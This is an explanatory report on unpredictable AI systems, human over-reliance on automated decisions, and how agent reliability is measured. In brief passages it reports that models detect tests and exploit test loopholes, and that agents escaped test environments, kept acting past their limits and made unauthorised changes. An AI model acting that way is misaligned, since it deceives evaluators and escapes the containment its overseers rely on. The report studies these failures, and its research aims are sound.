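# Unpredictable AI systems and human over-trust in software decisions

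## What automated decisions, trust and human oversight mean

Governments, banks, hospitals and employers use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a diagnosis or a job. Sometimes the software acts alone, but more often it produces a score or a recommendation that an employee approves. The software can fail in ways that neither its makers nor its users foresaw, and the employee, whose job is partly to catch such failures, can accept the output without checking it. Psychologists and engineers have studied this over-trust for decades in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Large and complex AI systems make both problems harder.

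An *automated decision* is a decision about a person or action, made either by software or by a person who adopts the software's output. *Decision support* is software that gives a score, recommendation or draft to a person who formally makes the decision. The two overlap when that person adopts the software's output, and many of the problems arise in these cases.

In a hypothetical benefits office, software compares claims with tax and bank records each night and flags some as probably fraudulent. In the morning an officer opens each flag and either confirms it, which stops the claimant's payments, or dismisses it. The software could be a machine-learning model or a list of fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, covers both kinds in its briefing on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). That seems right,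 since a claimant who loses rent money is harmed in either case.

### From advice to full automation

The office can give its software more or less power without changing the model. When the software has the least power, the officer sees a list of risk scores, reads the files and writes a reasoned decision. When it has more, the form arrives with "fraud" already ticked and the officer clicks to confirm. Approval by default gives it more still, because payments stop after two days unless the officer objects. When it has the most power, payments stop at once, and the officer finds out only if the claimant complains.

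Engineers have long graded this range. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels for automated driving. AI agents are AI systems that complete a task by taking a series of actions with tools. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade their autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator in the benefits office would direct each search of the records. An approver would hear from the agent only at steps someone had marked as risky, such as cutting off a payment, and an observer could only watch. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable system to consult its user before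 every action, or let a crude one run unattended.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models the person mathematically as an oracle, a term from computability theory for an outside function that a program calls and whose answer it takes as given. A call counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave the program with different sets of possible results. If the process contains no real queries, the person can at most halt it, which the paper calls trivial monitoring. A single real query at the very end is an endpoint action, and several with computation in between are an involved interaction. For example, an officer who can only choose "proceed" or "halt" is a trivial monitor. An officer who chooses between stopping the payment, asking for payslips and closing the case performs an endpoint action.

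These categories describe what a design allows people to do, which may differ from what they actually do. Suppose the officer is free to accept or reject each flag but confirms every one for a year. The same payments would have stopped without the officer. The claimants' outcomes depended on the software alone, so in practice the software made the decisions, regardless of whose name was on the letters.

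Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this quasi-automation, in which a person serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated system. Wagner lists seven signs of it, including too little time, training, support or information for the officer. Another is that the officer has to adapt to the system more than the system serves the officer. Heavy personal liability is also a sign, because it suggests that the employer wants someone to blame. The last is a lack of agency, meaning that the officer has no authority to change the result or hardly ever changes it. Wagner et al. (2025) also ask what options the person has. The label matters legally because rules that cover only fully automated decisions can stop applying once a human clicks a button.

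For the EDPS, a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume automation and put effective oversight in place. Wagner's last sign is easy to observe, but it would also apply to a diligent officer whose software is almost never wrong. The EDPS's test excludes that officer, but it depends on the officer's reasons, which log files don't record.

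### Human oversight

*Human oversight* means that a person monitors a system, judges its output and can intervene. The EDPS takes its version of this definition from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). An *override* is a decision by that person that departs from the system's recommendation.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more strictly, as a deliberate activity with named people assigned to it, and judges its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A signature on every file is therefore weak evidence of effective oversight. The paper also divides oversight into several layers. An officer who dismisses a bad flag works in real time. An analyst who notices that flags on self-employed claimants have doubled, and has the model retrained, does systemic oversight, and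 a compliance officer enforces the legal and contractual duties. The officer at the screen may have no chance of seeing a pattern that is obvious to the analyst. The paper argues that badly designed oversight can be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of control while making a person responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

*Trust* is an attitude towards a system, and *reliance* is the act of following it. The distinction comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), in which beliefs about a system feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this last step. An officer with 200 flags to clear by noon may distrust the software but still confirm them all. Another may trust it completely but check each file because the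 supervisor insists. Predicting reliance from a survey of trust would give the wrong answer for both officers.

Lee and See also consider how well trust matches what a system can do. They call a good match calibration; overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Statisticians use *calibration* differently, for the match between a stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. If software is calibrated in this sense, about 80 in 100 of the claims it scores as 80% likely to be fraudulent are fraudulent. Trust can also be too coarse, as when an officer trusts the software equally on wages, where it is excellent, and on rental income, where it is poor.

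The corresponding behavioural errors are *over-reliance*, following a system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*, rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

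The system can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table uses invented figures to show how three officers with different habits would handle 1,000 flags, 900 of them correct.

| | Reads the files | Rejects one flag in twenty at random | Confirms everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right, officer follows | 895 | 855 | 900 |
| System right, officer rejects (under-reliance) | 5 | 45 | 0 |
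| System wrong, officer follows (over-reliance) | 55 | 95 | 100 |
| System wrong, officer rejects | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement with the software | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Correct final decisions | 940 | 860 | 900 |

The officer who reads the files and the officer who rejects at random agree with the software equally often. Compared with the software alone, the first gets 40 more decisions right and the second gets 40 more wrong, so the office would do better without the second officer's review. The agreement rate doesn't show this difference because it counts every flag an officer follows, whether the flag was correct or wrong.

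There is also no single healthy agreement rate to aim for. A perfect officer would agree 90% of the time with software that is right 90% of the time, and 99% of the time with software that is right 99% of the time. If the office knows the software's accuracy, it can work out the minimum number of errors that officers missed. For example, if officers agree with 95% of the flags from a system that is 90% accurate, they have accepted at least 50 wrong flags in every 1,000. To learn more, someone has to establish the truth about a sample of claims, preferably without seeing the flags first.

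Researchers have not always kept to this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people taking AI advice and found that eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not show whether they were right to. The four outcomes also don't show whether the advice influenced the decision. An officer who had already spotted the fraud before seeing a correct flag agreed with the software without relying on it. For that reason, 20 of the 22 experiments recorded what people decided before they saw the advice. Researchers can then count how often good advice corrected a wrong first judgement and how often people kept to a right one despite bad advice.

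### Errors of commission and omission

All the claims in the table had flags. Most claims in a real office would not, and the officer may never open them.

An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice, as when the officer stops a payment on a false flag even though a payslip in the file disproves it. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a forged tenancy agreement goes through because no warning appeared. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA. Eighty undergraduates worked through a simplified flight simulation with 100 events that called for a response. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told these participants that the aid could make mistakes and that the other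 instruments were always accurate.

Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Yet they gave more correct responses overall, about 89 compared with 84, because the aid helped on the 88 events where it worked properly. Errors on the other twelve events cancelled more than half of that gain, but the higher total still counts against removing the aid.

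The participants also estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, yet they still followed most of its bad instructions. This is hard to explain if over-reliance is simply a matter of trusting the machine too much. The participants were students in a laboratory task, so the exact rates should not be assumed to apply to pilots or benefits officers.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour automated output over other available evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that the same mistaken act may or may not count as bias, depending on whether contrary evidence was within reach. An officer who confirms a false flag with nothing else to go on has been unlucky or poorly supported by their employer. They also distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the officer never opens the payslip, from a strong form,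 in which the officer reads it and still sides with the software. The two forms presumably need different remedies, since putting the payslip on the front page helps only with the weak form.

*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link complacency with missing advice and automation bias with incorrect advice. This distinction is useful but imprecise, because the weak form of automation bias looks much like complacency.

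### Opaque, random and unpredictable systems

People often call AI systems "black boxes", combining three properties that can each occur without the others. A system is opaque if people cannot see how its inputs lead to its outputs. It is random if the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. It is *unpredictable* to the extent that the people who build, use or oversee it cannot tell in advance what it will do or where it will fail.

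Suppose the office's fraud model is opaque because the firm that sold it keeps the workings secret. After five years of checked results, the staff know that the model goes wrong on people who have recently moved house and on hardly anyone else, so they can predict its failures quite well. Now suppose the office also picks two claims in every hundred for a full audit, using a lottery whose ten lines of code anyone may read. Nobody can say whose claim will come up, but everybody knows how the lottery behaves, so it is predictable in the sense that matters for oversight.

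In the third case, which people overlook, the office replaces its model with 3,000 published rules, each in plain language, which always give the same answer to the same claim. One rule adds up the wages received in a calendar month, and another flags anybody whose monthly wages exceed a limit. Some claimants get paid every two weeks, so twice a year they have three paydays in one month, and the software flags them all. Nobody predicted this, although the rules were public and consistent, because nobody had considered the two rules together with that pay cycle.

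Whether a system is unpredictable also depends on who is predicting it. The programmer may know about the three paydays while the officer does not, and that knowledge doesn't improve the office's oversight if the programmer never shares it. *Reliability* is how steadily a system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, which is different from its average accuracy. Software that is right on 90% of flags over the year might be right on 60% in a month with three paydays.

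The distinction affects what to fix. Explanations address opacity, but the EDPS warns that they mostly clarify routine decisions and may not expose a model's limits in unusual cases, where an overseer most needs help. Repeated runs reveal randomness, but they would not expose the error in the payday rules, which would give the same wrong answer every time.

### From error to harm

The worry about unpredictable software and over-trusting people is that an unforeseen error will occur, nobody will catch it, and harm will follow. Any of these steps may not happen. Of the 100 false flags in the table, the officer who reads the files stops 45. If 15 of the other 55 claimants get the decision reversed before they miss a payment, 40 people lose money. In general, the number of harmful decisions is the number of errors, times the share that nobody catches, times the share of uncaught errors that do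 harm.

The multiplication is safe only if each share is measured on the kind of error it is applied to. A catch rate from ordinary errors is weak evidence about errors that nobody expected. The officer's 45 catches may be mostly familiar mistakes, such as two claimants with the same name. A three-payday flag looks fine on the screen because the wages are real, the sum is correct and the total is over the limit. The officer might catch none of these, and hundreds would arrive in the same week. Other unforeseen errors might be easier to catch, since some are so bizarre that anyone would stop them.

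The person reviewing the software's decisions can also cause harm. In the table, the officer who rejects flags at random dismisses 45 correct ones, so public money goes to fraudulent claims that the software had found.

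## Why complex AI systems do things nobody foresaw

The programmer of the payday rules could have found the fault by reading them closely. Most modern AI systems have no such rules to read. Engineers give a program many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the program's outputs match the examples well. Nobody writes down how the program should treat a claimant with two employers. The engineers learn what it does by running it, and they can only run it on cases they have thought of.

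### Many models pass the same test

Suppose the firm that supplies the benefits office trains a fraud model on old claims and tests it on other claims from the same years, where it scores 90%. Training starts from random internal numbers, which depend on a setting called the random seed. Another seed would have produced a different model that also scored 90%. The two models might give opposite results for a new kind of claimant, such as a driver who finds work through an app. The test contained no such drivers, so the firm can't tell from the score which of the two models it has.

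D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data from the same source. They compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one.

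They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed in the last stage of training. The copies' accuracy varied significantly more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than it did on the standard test. Two copies whose confidence matched their accuracy about equally well on the familiar cameras differed markedly in this respect on the new one. For a clinic using the new camera, how well the model worked would have depended on which random seed was used in training.

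Models built since 2020 still have this problem. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final training errors all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then trained each model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Each example used only cities from the Americas or only cities from the rest of the world. The typical model got 89% of new questions of the same kind right, but on questions that mixed the two groups, each model's best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, depending on the model.

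Choosing the model with the lowest training error would hardly have helped. The 27 models with the lowest error included two of the 15 best performers on mixed questions, about as many as a random draw would give. The top tenth on a simple measurement of the models' internal state, taken before the further training, included seven of the 15. These were tiny models in an artificial world, so the size of the spread is weak evidence about commercial systems. Large commercial systems cost too much to train hundreds of times, so their makers rarely see the other models they might have ended up with.

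Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that without further assumptions, one cannot tell from results on familiar data which model will perform well on unfamiliar data. For the fraud model, the firm therefore needs some claims from app drivers, or a good reason to think those claims resemble the ones it has.

### Conditions change between training and use

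A model can also fail because it learned to rely on a clue that is missing when the model is used. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink was an excellent clue in the training photographs. In a clinic, the software would assess lesions before any doctor had marked them, so the ink would not be there.

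Retraining with a new seed would probably not have helped here, because the ink helped models predict accurately regardless of the seed. A firm can detect underspecification by training several copies of a model and checking whether they disagree on unusual cases. That test would miss this problem, because copies that all rely on the ink will give the same wrong answers.

*The Foreseeability Paradox*, a law article by Rane, gives two more examples. One image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, which was in the background of most of its wolf pictures. A self-driving Uber car hit a pedestrian because its software did not account for jaywalking. Neither problem takes advanced mathematics to understand afterwards, but to foresee the first, someone would have had to consider how the classifier would label a wolf on grass.

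A test can itself be an unusual condition for the newest general-purpose systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can pass for reasons that don't apply in real use.

### Wording and chance

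A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, computes its answer from the exact text it receives, so it may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another that means the same to a reader. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, describe a model that fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =". They tried 15 natural phrasings for each type of task on 32 models. Models trained further to follow instructions were less sensitive to wording than the raw versions, but wording still affected their answers to some questions, including easy ones.

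Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The sensitivity has probably shrunk since, but it has not disappeared. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) assumes that small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can still flip a model's performance, but it offers an economic theory of the problem, not measurements.

The same input can also produce different answers. A language model writes in small pieces, roughly words or parts of words. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely pieces come up. One different piece near the start can change everything after it, so an officer who submits the same claim twice might read "probably fraudulent" the first time and "insufficient evidence"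 the second.

Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the most likely piece, its answers to the same prompt often differ because of rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits can get two different results when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. The chips that run AI models split enormous sums into parts and work on them in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run. When two pieces are nearly tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the software picks.

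Rane goes too far in calling this variation inescapable for modern AI systems. Engineers can force a fixed order of addition, though this usually slows the system. But a customer who uses a model over the internet normally can't make that choice.

A model may misread a request the same way every time, so running it repeatedly and comparing the answers can miss the mistake. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this kind of check on models that write computer programs. (The title uses "underspecification" for vague requests, not for the training problem above.) Vague task descriptions made the answers 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. But on one set of short programming exercises, all ten programs behaved the same way for 50% to 73% of the vague tasks, depending on the model. The models also often missed what the person had meant.

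### Parts that nobody tested together

The discussion so far has covered the model on its own. In an office, it receives documents from a search tool, passes results to other software and is supervised by a person. The tool, the software or the person can change even when the model stays the same.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant whose search tool retrieves an outdated repair procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. The search tool found a relevant document, the model summarised it accurately and the technician did as instructed, so no single part appears to have failed. Pan and colleagues list other changes that can undermine a capable model, including an updated document collection, a late monitoring alert and an overly broad permission.

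Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If a system has five parts and each part has four versions in use, there are 1,024 combinations, not counting the different inputs users might type. Pan and colleagues therefore want engineers to retest the affected parts after every change, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer apply.

Adding a second model as a checker helps less than it seems to. Suppose each of two models misses 10% of errors. If their misses were independent, only 1% of errors would get past both. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. In the worst case, both models miss the same 10%, and the office has paid for a second model that catches nothing new.

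AI agents create further combinations, because each action changes the situation in which they take the next. Pan and colleagues discuss cybersecurity tests in which agents escaped their test environments and affected real systems while the usual safeguards were reduced or switched off. In their analysis, an agent found a way out through the network, kept acting past the intended limits and made unauthorised changes, while the people running the test had weak oversight of the environment.

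### Why people guess wrong about where a model will fail

Users could cope with much of this unpredictability if they knew where a system was weak, but they mostly judge it as they would a person. Someone who can do advanced calculus can almost certainly do simple calculus, so an interviewer can learn a lot from one hard question. AI systems break this pattern often enough that researchers call their abilities "jagged". According to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems as of February 2026 answered expert-level science questions but struggled with some seemingly simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

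Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how a better model can do more harm because people trust it with more tasks. For example, one model might do arithmetic perfectly and nothing else. A second might do arithmetic just as well and also solve multivariable calculus problems, but not simpler single-variable ones. A user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only arithmetic. After seeing the second solve a hard problem, the same user trusts it with all mathematics, so it makes more mistakes in use even though it is at least as good on every question.

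Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by collecting 18,972 cases in which someone saw a model's answer to one question and then judged how likely it was to answer another correctly. They used the results to predict which questions people would give different models. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on those questions, because people became overconfident in them after a short interaction. Newer models may have different weak spots, but the argument doesn't depend on which ones they have.

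In *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), participants predicted whether ChatGPT 3.5 would solve problems from school mathematics tests. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems, but participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones. As difficulty rose, their forecasts for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as their forecasts for another person, so they only partly adjusted for the difference between ChatGPT and people.

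In a second experiment, humans had solved 78% of an easy set of problems and 23% of a hard set, while the AI had solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. Participants could learn this from feedback, since they made 60 choices and saw the result of each. At the end, 34% of those who had worked with a chatty, named AI gave it both sets, compared with 15% of those who had been shown the same system as a neutral "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that a human-sounding interface makes the misjudgement worse.

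*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people also expect an AI's various abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence otherwise. When participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, their predictions were on average much closer to what humans choose than to what GPT-4o chose.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that current AI models are unpredictable because they lack some of the general abilities that human skills rest on, such as noticing one's own mistakes and changing course. These abilities usually let a person who is good at one thing get by at related things. Without some of them, a model's strong result on one task is weaker evidence of how it will do on another. Rane gives the example of an office vending machine that Anthropic put its Claude model in charge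 of. Claude stocked it with cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, which a person who could write Claude's emails would not have done.

How hard people find a question is still a useful guide to whether a model will get it wrong. On most of the tasks that Zhou and colleagues tested, models made more errors on questions that people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux found no such relationship, but they tested only one old model on one set of problems. Even so, Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which the models made no mistakes, so it was dangerous to skip checking an answer because the question seemed easy.

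It is less clear how strongly people react when an AI fails at something easy. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Some were sensible misunderstandings, while others were bizarre, like baby food advice in reply to a question about car seats. Of the parents who saw the sensible failures, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the lower figure looks like the beginning of under-reliance.

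Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected a similar result in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* but did not find it. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. More errors lowered the average bid from 27 cents to 21. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was designed to detect differences of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. The error pattern was also simple and participants saw a summary of it, so perhaps people don't mind a strange pattern of failure if they can see what it is.

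### Who could have foreseen it

If users can't be expected to foresee these failures, developers are the obvious people to do so, because they have the system, the computing power and the staff to test it. Rane's foreseeability paradox is that developers also have the least incentive to look for harmful behaviour. In negligence law, a defendant generally pays only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw and sells the product anyway therefore seems to be in a worse legal position than one who never looked. Trade secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to look. Rane wants the law to reverse this incentive by requiring developers of closed systems to investigate thoroughly how those systems behave and publish what they find.

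Rane concedes that developers have reasons to learn how their own systems behave, since they have to sell them. But they lack a reason to search hard for harm or to share the results. Companies do still search for some harms. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The paradox is probably strongest for mundane failures that harm somebody other than the company. A firm has much less to lose from a fraud model that misjudges app drivers, because the drivers are not its customers.

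### Does complexity make a system unpredictable?

Complexity alone doesn't determine whether a system surprises people: the payday rules were simple, and they surprised everyone. Anthis and colleagues point out that calculators are very unlike humans, yet people rely on them without hesitation because they know what calculators can do.

Predictability also depends on what is being predicted. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier with different random seeds. The copies labelled 75.9% of ordinary test pictures correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, so the score of a 51st copy would have been easy to forecast. Its label for a particular picture would have been harder to forecast, because any two copies gave different labels to about 16% of the pictures. Average accuracy also became less predictable when conditions changed.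 When the researchers made the pictures coarse and blocky, accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points.

Individual failures are partly predictable too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve. An office could use such estimates to decide which cases need a closer look, but not to decide which cases are safe.

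In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that no amount of testing would let a person accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. If someone could predict every decision, they could make the same decisions themselves, and so would be as smart as the system. That would contradict the definition of superintelligence.

The proof rules out only perfect prediction of every decision. It may still be possible to predict most of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. The proof also applies only to systems smarter than people, and none of the failures in this section needed superhuman intelligence. Its inference that anyone who can predict a decision could also make it assumes that the person predicts by thought alone. Someone with a copy of the program could predict its decision by running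 the copy first on the same inputs.

People can predict some things about an AI system without knowing exactly what it will do. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know which moves it would make, but they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy quotes similar points from critics of the idea that superintelligence is unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system's values would let people predict a good deal about its effects, and the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would at least rule out some outcomes. Yampolskiy still concludes that completely safe AI is impossible. That doesn't follow from unpredictable moves alone, because a system can be harmless whichever move it makes. For example, an agent with no means of stopping payments can't stop them. But such limits have to hold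 in practice, and agents have got out of their test environments.

The chess forecast works because the programmers wrote down what counts as winning. A fraud model learns its goal from examples, so the office may know quite well what the model will do with a typical claim and still not know whether it has learned to find fraud or something that happened to accompany fraud in the old files.

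## How the unpredictability of AI systems is measured

Developers usually test an AI system by running it once on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and reporting the share it gets right. If the supplier of the fraud model reports 90%, the office still can't tell whether the model gets the same claims wrong every time or different ones on each run, or whether its confidence drops when it is wrong. To find out, someone has to repeat the tasks, alter them and prompt the model for a confidence score with each answer.

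*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the reliability of AI agents in four parts, taken from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability, used more narrowly than usual, is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does.

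Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that take several steps to answer, such as searching the web and then reading a spreadsheet. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times.

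### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures how steadily an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time (p = 0.9) scores 0.8², or 0.64. Its chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so if an office gave it the same job every weekday, there would be about a 41% chance of at least one failure by Friday.

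Five runs give only a rough estimate of p. For a task with a true p of 0.9, the measured score would average about 0.71, which is too high because five successes by chance count as perfect consistency. More seriously, the formula in the paper's first draft overstated the spread of pass-or-fail results, so every task with mixed results scored zero. Four readers spotted the mistake. Outcome consistency figures quoted from that draft are too low.

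Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the corrected scores, which range from 0.55 to 0.87 when averaged over the two benchmarks. An agent can score high and still be inaccurate. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent answered 79.2% of the questions correctly and the least accurate answered 12.9%, yet both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency. The less accurate agent scored that high because it mostly failed the same questions each time.

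Rabanser and colleagues also compared the steps agents took to reach a result. Agents chose much the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders, which makes their work harder to audit. The cost and time of a task varied too, especially on GAIA. Some of this variety may be welcome in a creative task, so the researchers suggest leaving out the measures of action and order for tasks where such consistency doesn't matter.

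### Robustness

To measure robustness, the team divided each agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, capping the result at 1. They tried three kinds of change. In the first, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, though some calls recovered on a retry. In the second, they changed the data's format, for example by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. In the third, they had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite each request in five ways that kept the meaning but added typos, abbreviations and other habits of real users.

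Most agents coped well with the faults and the new formats. Rewording caused more trouble, with scores on GAIA ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. An agent that can recover from a server error may still fail because a customer typed "pls" and left out the capitals. The near-perfect scores on the fault and format tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because those tests covered only a small part of what changes in a real office.

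The ratio can also make a weak agent look better than it is, because such an agent has little accuracy to lose. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a robustness score of 0.98 on τ-bench for that model, the oldest of the 15, though it completed only 20.5% of the tasks.

### Calibration and discrimination

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They then measured two things that people often confuse.

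Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate on average. The researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and found the gap in each group between average confidence and success rate. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The researchers paired every success with every failure, and the score is the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Random confidence levels would score about 0.5.

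The 1,000 fraud flags from the benefits office, of which 900 were correct, show the difference between calibration and discrimination. If the software gives every flag a confidence of 90%, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help an officer decide which flags to check. If it instead gives every correct flag 60% and every wrong one 50%, it is badly calibrated, with a score of 0.59, but its discrimination is perfect, and an officer who checked only the flags marked 50% would find all 100 errors.

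Rabanser and colleagues combine calibration and discrimination in the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0). They use it as the overall score for predictability and say that it gives agents a high score only when their confidence is good in both respects. That claim is too strong, because in the example the software that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.91, while the software that finds every error scores 0.83. The paper also reports the calibration and discrimination scores separately, and an office deciding which cases to check should look at discrimination first.

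Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved less consistently. It generally improved on τ-bench, although for most models, setting aside low-confidence answers still hardly raised accuracy. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Averaged over both benchmarks, the most accurate of the 15 agents had a discrimination score of 0.54, which was tied for the lowest and barely better than chance.

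### Broken rules

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule and the average severity of those violations. Each task's severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how serious its worst violation is. The rules for τ-bench include checking a customer's identity and refunding the correct amount. GPT-4o read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

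Newer models broke far fewer rules. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku followed every rule in 36% of tasks and had a safety score of 0.55. GPT-5.5, released two years later, scored 0.96, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but their safety score can hide them too. An agent that deleted the customer database in one of every hundred tasks and otherwise behaved perfectly would still get a safety score of 0.99.

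### How much reliability has improved

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The paper concludes that this score rose only a little over 24 months of new models, while accuracy climbed steadily. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

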